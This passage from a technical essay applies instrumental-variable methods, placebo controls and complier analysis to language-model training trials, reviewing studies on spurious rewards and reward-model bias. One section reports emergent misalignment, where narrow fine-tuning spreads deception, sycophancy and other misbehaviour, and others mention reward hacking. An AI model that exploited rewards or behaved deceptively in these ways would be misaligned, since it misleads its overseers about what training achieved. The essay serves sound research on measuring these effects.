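In the last population, absorption has no effect. More runs of the same kind would not distinguish the three populations, so the case for exclusion has to rest on something other than such runs.

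### Why training has no exact counterpart to blinding

In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who has the drug, so patients on the drug have no reason to be more hopeful than the others, and doctors have no reason to give them extra care. Hernán and Robins treat effective double-blinding as what secures exclusion. Mealli and Pacini (2011), in *Using secondary outcomes and covariates to sharpen inference in instrumental variable settings*, likewise find exclusion plausible in blinded trials and doubtful in open ones. They cite a reanalysis by Hirano and colleagues of a study that randomly encouraged flu vaccination. The reanalysis suggested that the encouragement, rather than the vaccine, could have produced the apparent benefit.

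Blinding works in a drug trial because assignment is only information until the patient takes the drug. The drug cannot affect a never-taker. In a training run, assignment is a series of changes to the model's parameters. A run that fails to absorb the signal has still gone through all of those changes, and it ends with different parameters from the matching placebo run. Hiding the assignment from the model would not prevent this. The experimenter also cannot simply leave out the changes that cause side effects, because a single update to one set of parameters may produce both the rewarded behaviour and the side effects.

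Blinding the people involved is still worthwhile. Developers who know which runs have the informative reward may restart those runs when they go badly, and auditors who know may judge them more kindly. But blinding removes only the direct effects that arise from people's behavior.

### A placebo that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a reward that carries no information can still affect a model substantially, unlike an inert capsule. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, where it scored 49.4% before training.

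| What the reward favoured | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Training on coin tosses did little for most models from other families and made some worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the Qwen model's gain to its existing habit of writing Python code, which it could not run. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its responses, and those responses were more often correct. Training on coin tosses raised the share to about 95%. Making the untrained model begin each response with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

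It is less clear why coin-toss rewards would strengthen a habit. One possible reason is clipping, which GRPO uses to limit the factor by which one update can raise the probability of a fragment of text. A likely fragment can therefore gain more probability than an unlikely one before it reaches the limit, which could favour whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues saw no comparable gain over 650 steps without clipping, though those runs varied greatly with the seed. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping as the explanation and adds that the gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability.

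Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of fragments, which they calculate is too few to provide a useful signal. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also found gains in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs, and they argue that coin-toss rewards do less damage to models that are usually right. If $n_c$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are correct, the correct responses lose an average total of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in reward relative to the group. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this is the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, so coin tosses leave them with no advantage on average. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why strong models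 train more steadily than of why they improve.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the model scored far better without the standard chat template even before reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 points before any reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that gains from reinforcement learning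 should at least exceed what better prompting achieves alone.

Memorised test problems cannot be the whole explanation, because rewards assigned by coin toss have also raised scores on synthetic problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B with such rewards. Across twelve checkpoints from the later part of the model's original training, the average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Most of the largest average gain came from four of that checkpoint's eight runs, in which accuracy rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%.

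Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the model must be drawing on its existing knowledge and its prompts. In one experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unresolved.

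For a trial of mathematical skill, these gains would mostly weaken the first stage. Runs that improve under coin-toss rewards are always-takers, and correct rewards beat coin-toss rewards by only 7.7 points on the original Qwen model. The changes in style threaten exclusion. Code use kept rising under coin-toss rewards, whereas under correct rewards it rose quickly and then declined. If writing code affected a later audit, subtracting the placebo group's result would not remove that effect, because the two groups would differ in how much code they wrote.

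### Gains that do not depend on the intended lesson

Preference training shows a similar pattern. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked whether a model learns to reason better because the preferred answers are correct. They used DPO to train Nemotron-8B on solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems, paired in four ways. Before this training, the model averaged about 71.1% on mathematics tests. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, the best of the four results. Preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones also helped, and pairs of two incorrect solutions gave the smallest gain, to 71.9%.

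So roughly 0.8 points of the 1.9-point gain remained when no solution in the data was correct. These differences are small, and chance could account for part of them. Lee, Zhou and colleagues think the model learned from differences in reasoning quality, such as whether each step followed from the previous one. If so, an experimenter who defined absorption as a preference for correct answers would be measuring the wrong thing. The remaining gain could also come from the general effects of training on worked solutions. The study can't separate the two explanations because it had no control with randomly ordered pairs.

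*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) did include such controls. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator and had some of them also practise predicting their next observation. Agents that practised on the true observations succeeded in 68.6% of tasks with one seed and 57.9% with another. Agents that practised on meaningless targets, such as shuffled observations or random words, succeeded in 78.8% (an average over several kinds of target) and 67.9%. A control that used the same amount of computing but had no target to learn reached only 48.6%. The additional updates therefore seem to have helped regardless of their content. With a larger model, the content did matter, and true observations gave worse results. Two of the three runs on them became stuck in a failing state, while none of the runs on meaningless targets did.

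Informative rewards can also have side effects that uninformative ones lack. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained 16 pairs of branched copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a simple button game. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's came at random. Schulz then taught both copies a new task. Early in that training, the probability of a correct answer rose 8.7 points more in the copies with informative rewards, which were ahead in all 16 pairs.

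In a related experiment, the copies chose their own answers, and Schulz added reference copies that did no reward learning. Copies with uninformative rewards later learned about as fast as the reference copies, so this placebo had almost no effect. Copies with informative rewards gained 3.8 points more than the reference copies. On two of the four versions of the new task, they started behind their twins but still overtook them, so testing their answers beforehand would have wrongly favored the twins.

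These are very small models playing toy games. If larger models behave similarly, exclusion would be in doubt whenever developers train a model further between the reward and the audit. Two runs with the same measured disposition could respond differently to the later training because of the rewards they received earlier.

### Is emergent misalignment a direct effect?

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from narrow fine-tuning to unrelated questions. At first, it looks like a clear failure of exclusion. Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives their figures as 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

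Other narrow data can have larger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Reinforcement learning has also produced the effect, when models learned to exploit flaws in their rewards.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest controlled comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, with only one seed per combination, and tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, using 3,202 items. They left out any item on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the content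 of the answers caused the change, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself.

Whether this breaks exclusion depends on what counts as absorption. If absorption means writing insecure code, the signal has a direct effect. The security-course version also taught models to write insecure code, but without most of the wider misalignment, so writing such code can't be what causes that misalignment. A model might instead learn to act as a reckless or malicious character who would naturally write insecure code and give bad advice. If absorption means taking on that character, the signal does act through absorption, and the first definition was too narrow.

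Nadaf's experiments support the broader definition. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same text under instructions that described its author as reckless or cautious, and found a small set of directions in which the model's activations differed. Blocking those directions throughout a narrow fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Blocking the identified directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour the run was meant to teach, which suggests that the narrow and broad changes depend on the same directions. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated questions.

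But other results weaken the case for a single shared character. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs on code, the security-course version produced at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure version (4.5–8.0% against 1.8–5.2%), so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found does not hold for every model. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. A single measure of "the character" might therefore miss part of what a model learned.

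Absorption can also be defined too broadly. If it includes every kind of misbehaviour that the signal might cause, it will eventually include the outcome. Exclusion would then hold by definition, and the estimate would not measure what absorption causes.

### How much bias a direct effect causes

Let $Y(z,d)$ be a run's outcome under assignment $z$ and absorption $d$. Exclusion requires $Y(1,d)=Y(0,d)$. If it fails, assignment changes the outcomes of never-takers by $Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)$ and those of always-takers by $Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)$. For a complier the change has two parts:

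$$Y(1,1)-Y(0,0)=\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)}_{\text{effect of absorption}}+\underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{direct effect}} .$$

Let $\tau_c$ be the average effect of absorption among compliers and $\bar\delta$ the average direct effect over all runs. Without defiers, the first stage is $p_c$, and

$$\frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{first stage}}=\frac{p_c\,\tau_c+\bar\delta}{p_c}=\tau_c+\frac{\bar\delta}{p_c}.$$

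If absorption lowers the compliers' failure rate by 30 points, the signal directly lowers every run's failure rate by 5 points, and the first stage is 0.5, then the intention-to-treat effect is $0.5\times(-30)-5=-20$ points. Dividing by the first stage gives −40 points instead of −30, so a 5-point direct effect causes a 10-point error. The error is larger than the direct effect because the ratio attributes the direct improvement in every run to the compliers alone.

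| First stage | Bias from a direct effect of −5 points |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −6 points |
| 0.50 | −10 points |
| 0.228 | −22 points |
| 0.10 | −50 points |

The value of 0.228 comes from the painkiller study that Hernán and Robins examined. In that study, a direct effect of only 0.31 bleeds per 100 patients would have produced the whole gap between the study's estimate and the randomised trial's result. If few runs absorb a training method, an estimate based on it would be just as sensitive to small side effects.

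### Choosing a placebo

Any effect that informative and placebo training share cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's results from the other's. Exclusion therefore allows training to have side effects, as long as they are the same in both groups. A good placebo reproduces as many of the side effects of informative training as possible.

| Control condition | What it matches | What can still differ |
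|---|---|---|
| No further training | The starting checkpoint | Every effect of training |
| Coin-toss rewards | Prompts, steps and optimiser | The spread of the scores and the direction of the updates |
| Shuffled scores | The same, and the scores given to each group of responses | The direction of the updates |
| Reward for an irrelevant behaviour | Prompts, steps, optimiser and a consistent push in one direction | Side effects of either behaviour |

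Shuffling is better than tossing coins, but neither gives the model anything consistent to learn. Random updates partly cancel out while informative ones accumulate, so the informative runs may end up further from their starting point after the same number of steps. Schulz leaves open whether the faster learning in the button-game experiments requires rewards that depend on the answers or just training that consistently pushes the model in one direction.

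Rewarding an irrelevant behaviour, such as a particular style of punctuation, could help to test whether the training signal acts only through being absorbed. Medical researchers sometimes use an "active placebo", a drug that imitates the side effects of the drug being tested, for a similar reason. The irrelevant behaviour must not affect the audit, and the experimenter should try to make the two rewards change the model by similar amounts overall.

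The effects of a placebo also depend heavily on the starting model, as the results for Qwen and OLMo-2 show. An experimenter can measure these effects by adding a third branch with no further training. If placebo training alone moves the audit result by 20 points, the side effects are unlikely to all cancel exactly.

### Checking for effects on never-takers

If the exclusion restriction holds, a never-taker has the same outcome in either group, so any difference is evidence of a direct effect. An ordinary trial can't make this comparison because nobody knows which placebo runs are never-takers. Mealli and Pacini work out how much can be learned from the data without the exclusion restriction. By their formulas, the never-takers' failure rate under placebo training in the invented trial could be anything from 0% to 100%. Their rate under the informative reward is 60%, so the direct effect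 on them could be anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points.

They show that other data can narrow such a range. A feature measured before randomisation must have the same distribution among never-takers in both groups, so it helps identify them. If it predicted compliance perfectly, the range would shrink to a single number. With branched runs, the experimenter can identify the never-takers and compare the audit results of each one's two branches.

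This is the most direct check available, but small effects are hard to detect with it. In the population with a 5-point direct effect, never-takers fail the audit 65% of the time under placebo training and 60% under the informative reward. With 40 never-taker pairs whose branches fail independently, the margin of error for that difference is about 21 points. Detecting the effect with 80% probability would take about 1,500 pairs. Closely matching the randomness between branches, or using a graded audit score instead of pass/fail, would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot.

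The check can also indicate a direct effect where none exists. In the earlier example of lucky and unlucky branches, where absorption has no effect on the audit and luck is independent between branches, the apparent never-takers are checkpoints whose informative branch was unlucky. Those branches fail 60% of the time, while the placebo branches from the same checkpoints fail 40% of the time, so the informative reward appears to do 20 percentage points of direct harm. A yes-or-no threshold for absorption can cause a similar error, because runs that absorb only part of the signal may count as never-takers.

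Finding no difference would be reassuring about never-takers but would leave the question open for compliers. Some models may fail to absorb a signal because training changes them very little, and those models would also have the fewest side effects. Always-takers, which do have the behaviour, provide a second check.

### Comparing two training signals

If two signals teach the same disposition, each gives a separate estimate of the disposition's effect. In the table below, the true effect of absorption is −30 points throughout, and signal A also has a direct effect of −5 points.

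| Signal | Direct effect | First stage | Intention-to-treat effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 points | 0.50 | −20 points | −40 points |
| B, same direct effect as A | −5 points | 0.25 | −12.5 points | −50 points |
| B, half the direct effect of A | −2.5 points | 0.25 | −10 points | −40 points |

When the direct effects are equal, the ratios disagree, so the analyst can see there is a problem. The analyst could also correct for it by dividing the difference in intention-to-treat effects (−7.5 points) by the difference in first stages (0.25), which gives the true −30. But when the direct effects are proportional to the first stages, both ratios are wrong by the same amount, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

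That kind of agreement is a danger in training. A second signal is easy to create by randomising some of the first signal's rewards, as Schulz proposes for a different purpose, but this dilution would probably weaken the side effects along with the lesson. Two signals of different kinds, such as a reward and a set of documents describing the behaviour, are less likely to have matching side effects.

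Disagreement between the ratios is also hard to interpret, because each ratio describes the compliers of its own signal. A weak signal may reach only the models that learn most easily, and absorption may affect those models differently from others. The two signals might also teach different things yet produce the same score on the absorption test, as happened with the two kinds of training that Kutasov and colleagues compared on honeypots.

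### Reporting how the estimate depends on exclusion

Since none of these checks can establish that the direct effect is zero, an analyst can instead report what the estimate would be at other values. Conley, Hansen and Rossi set out methods for this in *Plausibly Exogenous* (2012). The simplest is to choose a range of plausible direct effects, subtract each one from the intention-to-treat effect before dividing, and report all the resulting intervals together. For the invented trial, with 100 runs in each group, the results are:

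| Assumed direct effect | Estimated effect of absorption | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points | −50 points | −74 to −26 |
| 0 | −40 points | −64 to −16 |
| −5 points | −30 points | −55 to −5 |
| −10 points | −20 points | −45 to +5 |

An analyst who believes the direct effect lies within 5 points of zero would report a range from −74 to −5 for the effect of absorption. This range is wide, but it still supports the conclusion that absorption reduces failures. It no longer does once the analyst allows for a direct effect of about −8 points.

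A range gives its extremes the same weight as its centre, so Conley, Hansen and Rossi also allow a probability distribution for the direct effect. If that distribution has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval runs from about −71 to −9. The approach is simple to apply and makes the assumption explicit, but the answer depends on a range or distribution that the trial can't supply.

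Pilot runs could provide some evidence for the range. If shuffled scores and a reward for an irrelevant behaviour lead to audit failure rates that differ by 8 points, the analyst has little reason to assume that the informative reward's side effects match either placebo's to within 5 points. The experimenter should fix the range before the main trial, because afterwards they could easily choose one that just excludes zero.

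## Can the reward model itself serve as the instrument?

Two published proposals apply instrumental variables to rewards, but neither estimates what absorbing a reward does to a model. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning as Debiasing*, use the reward model as an instrument to make language models write less toxic and biased text. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ernest Fokoué, proposes randomly assigning response templates to remedy reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what people wanted. The table compares both with a trial that randomly assigns runs to a reward.

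| | Instrument | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trial | Random assignment to a reward | Absorption | Later behaviour |
| Xia and colleagues | The reward model | The language model | The text it writes |
| Fokoué | A random response template | The quality of a response | Human preference |

### A causal graph for toxic text

Xia and colleagues start with a model that writes something toxic after a harmless prompt. Their example prompt contains the words "99 percent sure". If expressions of certainty often appear near insults in the pretraining data, the model may continue with an insult.

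In their causal graph, the pretraining data ($U$) affect both the language model ($L$) and the prompts people give it ($X$). The prompt affects the output ($Y$) and also the model, because some research suggests that reading a prompt changes a model's behaviour much as a training step would. Besides the model's own effect on its output, two paths therefore connect them:

$$L\leftarrow U\rightarrow X\rightarrow Y\qquad\text{and}\qquad L\leftarrow X\rightarrow Y .$$

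Xia and colleagues treat these paths as confounding. They then add the reward model ($R$), with a single arrow to $L$. For $R$ to be an instrument, they require that it not inherit biases from the pretraining data or the prompt, and that it affect the output only by changing the language model. The first requirement corresponds to independence, and the second is the exclusion restriction.

The argument for using the reward model as the instrument is plausible at first sight. A reward model scores text during training but doesn't generate the output afterwards, so it has no obvious way to affect that output except through the language model. If the output for a given prompt changes after training, the reward must have changed it, and if it stays the same, the old associations presumably still determine it.

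### From a causal effect to a training weight

Instrumental-variable methods often assume linear relationships, which Xia and colleagues consider unrealistic for a language model. They therefore don't estimate an effect. Instead, they use the comparison to decide how much each example should count in training. The original model and the model in training each respond to the same prompt, and the reward model scores both responses. The example's weight is the size of the difference,

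$$w=\lvert r_{\text{init}}-r\rvert ,$$

which they rescale and multiply by the example's loss. Training then concentrates on prompts where the reward has changed most. The rest of the procedure is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

They tested the method on GPT-2, using sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that tends to draw toxic continuations. They used an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model and two other classifiers to check the results. The last column gives perplexity, a measure of fluency where lower is better. A dash marks a result they did not report.

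| Training | Toxicity, reward model | Toxicity, other classifiers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.117 | 0.205 and 0.089 | 32.5 |
| PPO | 0.083 | 0.175 and 0.078 | 31.3 |
| Weighted PPO | 0.049 | 0.145 and 0.057 | 30.9 |
| PPO, no penalty for drift | 0.034 | – | 88.9 |
| Weighted PPO, no penalty for drift | 0.025 | – | 90.2 |

With the weights, GPT-2 also continued film reviews more positively (0.891 against 0.839 for PPO), and the small model T5 wrote less biased news summaries. The main results are averages over three runs. The improvement on the other classifiers makes it less likely that the model simply exploited errors in its reward.

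### Why better scores do not validate the instrument

A method can lower toxicity without valid causal reasoning behind it. Ordinary PPO without the drift penalty reached a toxicity of 0.034, lower than the 0.049 of weighted PPO with the penalty. It did so by ruining the model's fluency, so it isn't a better method, and its low toxicity isn't evidence about an instrument.

The weights could also help simply by concentrating training on difficult examples, which benefits many training methods. They were larger on average for more toxic prompts, where GPT-2's responses needed more correction. Xia and colleagues point out that some harmless prompts also received large weights. One was a complaint about junk food in cinemas, which the original GPT-2 continued with an attack on liars and conspiracy theories. They attribute this to associations in the pretraining data, but a toxic first response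 followed by a clean second one produces a large weight whatever caused the toxicity.

The weight doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. At the first training step, the original model and the model in training are identical. If they sample their responses, the two scores will differ by chance, so the weight measures how varied the model's responses are. Later weights mix this variation with the effect of training. Because the weight is an absolute value, a response that got worse by 0.5 also gets the same weight as one that improved by 0.5, although PPO still determines the direction of the update. Xia and colleagues compared their method only with PPO, supervised fine-tuning and the original model. Testing versions that shuffled the weights among the examples, or based them only on the toxicity of the original response, would have helped to show where the benefit came from.

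A more basic difficulty is that an instrument must take at least two values, and within each task every reinforcement learning run used the same reward model. The only available comparison is therefore between the model before and after training. That comparison needs no instrument, because it holds the pretraining data and the prompt fixed, which already blocks both confounding paths in the graph. But it can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect that any training on those prompts would have had. Separating them would require placebo training in some runs.

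### What the two requirements leave out

The second requirement is easy to meet because the treatment is broad. In the graph, $L$ stands for the whole language model, so every change training makes to the parameters, including any side effects, counts as part of the treatment.

When the treatment is defined this broadly, however, every run adheres, because training always changes the parameters. The first stage is therefore 1, and dividing by it would leave PPO's change in toxicity at 0.083 − 0.117 = −0.034. Even with a placebo group, the result would be an intention-to-treat effect, and compliers would have no special role. To learn what one disposition does, an experimenter has to measure it separately, and then the exclusion restriction becomes doubtful again.

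It is doubtful that a reward model meets the first requirement. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. The study used 54 variations of a question about the greatest thing ever, including versions about the worst thing ever, and ranked one-word answers by their reward. Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and independence, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, even before any instruction training.

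Christian and colleagues then trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. On a set of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In their other runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data.

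This matters for an instrument because developers often build the reward model from the same language model as the policy. Suppose an analyst compares Llama policies trained with Llama-based reward models and Gemma policies trained with Gemma-based ones. The two groups differ both in their rewards and in the values their policies had before this training. Pretraining therefore confounds the comparison by affecting both the supposed instrument and the outcome, which violates the first requirement.

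Random assignment would solve this without an unbiased reward model. If an experimenter randomly assigns a reward model to each run, the model's inherited values can't be related to anything about the run. Those values can still violate the exclusion restriction. For example, a Gemma-based reward for admitting mistakes might also teach a policy to write more warmly, which could affect an audit. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not fully meet the requirements, and link this to the difficulty of training a high-quality, unbiased reward model. Even with a better reward model, the instrument would be the random choice of which runs it trains, not the model itself.

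### Random templates for responses

Fokoué's proposal does include a random draw. He describes reward hacking with a diagram in which a response $D$ has surface features $X$, such as length or bullet points, and these raise the reward model's estimate $\hat Y$ of how much people like the response. Unobserved aspects of preference, $U$, affect both that estimate and the true preference $Y$:

$$D\rightarrow X\rightarrow\hat Y\leftarrow U\rightarrow Y .$$

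To find how much the quality of a response really matters, Fokoué suggests assigning each response a random template $Z$ that constrains its format independently of its content, and calculating

$$\hat\tau_{\text{IV}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,D)} .$$

This is the familiar ratio in another form. With two templates, each covariance equals $P(Z=1)P(Z=0)$ times the difference between the two groups' averages. The probabilities cancel, leaving the difference in average preference divided by the difference in average quality.

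Because the template is drawn at random, it satisfies independence, which Xia and colleagues' reward model does not. But relevance and exclusion conflict. A template that constrains only the format doesn't change the quality of the content, so the first stage is zero and the ratio is undefined. If people still prefer the responses from one template, it must be because of the format, so exclusion fails. Counting good formatting as part of quality would make the estimate include the influence that Fokoué wants to remove.

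People's choices correlate with format. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that both human judges and GPT-4 favoured longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined votes in a French arena, where users compare answers from two models. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 20.3% higher odds of winning among the lowest-rated models and 13.5% higher odds among the highest-rated. Lists were associated with higher odds for the lowest-rated models and lower odds for the highest-rated. These associations may reflect a preference for the formatting itself, or better answers may simply use more of it. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed. Fokoué's random templates would suit that experiment well, with format as the treatment.

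Estimates from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) give an idea of how large the bias could be. With judged accuracy and other features held fixed, a response one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time, 10 points above an even chance. A response scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, or about 6 points of win rate per point of accuracy in that range. Suppose these effects are causal and add up, and that a template makes responses one standard deviation longer and half a point more accurate. It would raise the win rate by about 10 points through length and 3 through accuracy. Dividing the total gain in win rate by the gain in accuracy would give 13 ÷ 0.5 = 26 points of win rate per point of accuracy, more than four times the true effect of about 6.

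A better instrument for quality would vary the content at random and hold the format fixed. For example, an experimenter could let the model revise a random half of its responses, then convert every response, revised or not, to plain text of similar length before anyone judged them.

The diagram also describes a different problem from the one that instruments solve. In it, $\hat Y$ measures the true preference $Y$ badly, but nothing causes both the response and $Y$, so there is no confounding between them to correct. The formula requires $Y$ itself, so an analyst would have to use people's votes instead of $\hat Y$, and format may influence those votes too.

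Fokoué simulates reward hacking but doesn't test the instrument. He uses double machine learning instead, which predicts both treatment and outcome from recorded features and then checks whether the unexplained parts are related. Length had no effect on preference in the simulation, but a conventional regression gave it a weight of about 0.53. Double machine learning reduced that weight to about zero. Because the method adjusts for recorded features, it lacks the main advantage of an instrument, which can deal with confounders that weren't recorded.

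For the narrower question of what a reward model responds to, an experimenter can change the responses directly. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite a response so that one attribute changes, such as its sentiment. Rewriting tends to change other things as well, so *RATE* rewrites the response a second time to restore the attribute. It then compares the rewards for the two rewrites, so the side effects of rewriting should largely cancel, much as those of training do with a good placebo.

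### Correcting the reward is a different problem

Other researchers apply causal methods to the preference data to work out what the reward should be, rather than what absorbing it does to a model. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, point out that people who like hateful text are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. They remove this confounding by using data in which texts were randomly assigned to readers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines a similar problem that arises when users write their own prompts, since what they ask is related to what they want from an answer. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, shows that a model can learn from a confounder. Answers posted on a question-and-answer site on Mondays scored higher, probably because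 the site had more visitors. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to those answers, and DPO raised the share of the model's responses containing "Happy" from 13.7% to 21.2%. His remedy subtracts the confounder's estimated effect from the reward. In simulations with news headlines, he used an instrument to estimate that effect, but the treatment was a topic's popularity and the outcome was readers' engagement, so he too was correcting the reward rather than measuring its absorption.

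Newer corrections work inside the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features that should determine a reward from those that shouldn't, such as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects the scores of a finished reward model. The corrections improved policies trained on the resulting preferences. But across the reward models, accuracy on standard reward benchmarks was not correlated with policy performance, so a more accurate signal doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn more from it. The reward model with the best benchmark results often produced weaker policies than corrected versions of the others.

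## What can be concluded about all models, and from how many runs?

Even if a trial randomly assigns rewards to training runs and the exclusion restriction holds, the estimate describes only compliers. It is also imprecise unless the trial has many runs, which are expensive. A larger budget can make the estimate more precise but would not extend it beyond compliers.

### The dispute over compliers

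Researchers usually decide what they want to know before they choose a method, but those who use an instrument often do the reverse and report the complier effect because it is the average their data can supply. Economists call this effect the LATE, and Imbens quotes one of them, Angus Deaton, as saying, "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE." Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, repeat Deaton's comparison of these researchers to a drunk who looks only under the lamp post and then declares that whatever he found was what he wanted.

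Imbens accepts that compliers are seldom a group anyone set out to study, but he defends the estimate for them as the best available in a second-best situation. If a drug trial had enrolled only men, he argues, its investigators should report the result for men and admit that it doesn't cover women, rather than discard it.

Swanson and Hernán reply that no policy can be aimed at compliers, because nobody can identify them the way a doctor can identify which patients are men. Extending the result to everyone else would require effects to be similar across groups, and analysts often settle for the complier effect because they doubt that they are. Which patients are compliers also depends on the instrument, so two instruments in one study can give different estimates of the same treatment's effect.

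In his *Rejoinder* (2014), Imbens notes that compliers are sometimes the right group to study. Men who served in Vietnam only because of their lottery number are arguably the ones for whom the effect of service matters most. He adds that even a trial with perfect adherence rarely enrols exactly the population a later decision concerns.

Both sides are partly right when the units are training runs. It is a serious problem that the estimate depends on the instrument, because developers change their training methods constantly. Suppose only the 20% of runs that learn most easily absorb a short course of training, and absorption lowers their audit failure rate by 20 points. With a longer course, another 50% of runs also absorb the training, and their rate falls by 50 points. The complier effect is −20 points for the short course and −41 for the long one, although the disposition is the same and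 both trials are sound. A new optimiser or base model could shift the estimate in the same way.

Compliers are easier to identify here than in medicine. Branched runs can reveal them if the randomness in the two branches is well matched. Some behaviours, such as using an invented code word, also never appear without the signal. Tang, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Complier General Causal Effect in Randomized Controlled Trials with One-Sided Noncompliance*, analyse trials of this kind, in which nobody in the control group can take the treatment. An experimenter could then examine the compliers in the treated group directly, as in the vitamin A trial, but still could not determine the effect on the whole population.

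### Which number a developer needs

The right estimate depends on the decision. The last column uses the invented trial of 200 runs.

| Decision | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use this training on the next run | Intention-to-treat effect | −20 points |
| Whether the disposition itself reduces failures | Complier effect | −40 points, in half of runs |
| Whether to look for training that every run would absorb | Average effect in all runs | −53 to −3 points |
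| Whether to release a run that has passed the absorption test | Failure rate of such runs | 10% |

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of applying the procedure, including runs in which the model doesn't absorb the training signal. Estimating it doesn't require the exclusion or monotonicity assumptions. But it compares informative training with placebo training. If a developer's real alternative is no further training, the trial also needs a control group that gets none.

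The complier effect is more useful for explanation, because an intention-to-treat effect of −20 points could mean that training produced a strong disposition in half of the runs or a weaker one in all of them. The two cases would suggest different next steps.

The last row has no close parallel in medicine, where a doctor can't discard the patients who don't take a drug. A developer can discard the runs that don't absorb a signal and release one that does. Confounding doesn't matter for predicting the failure rate of runs that absorb the signal, as long as future runs come from the same process.

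### Bounds on the average effect

The third row gives a range because the trial never shows what the outcomes would be for never-takers if they absorbed the signal, or for always-takers if they didn't. Calculating the range takes only simple arithmetic.

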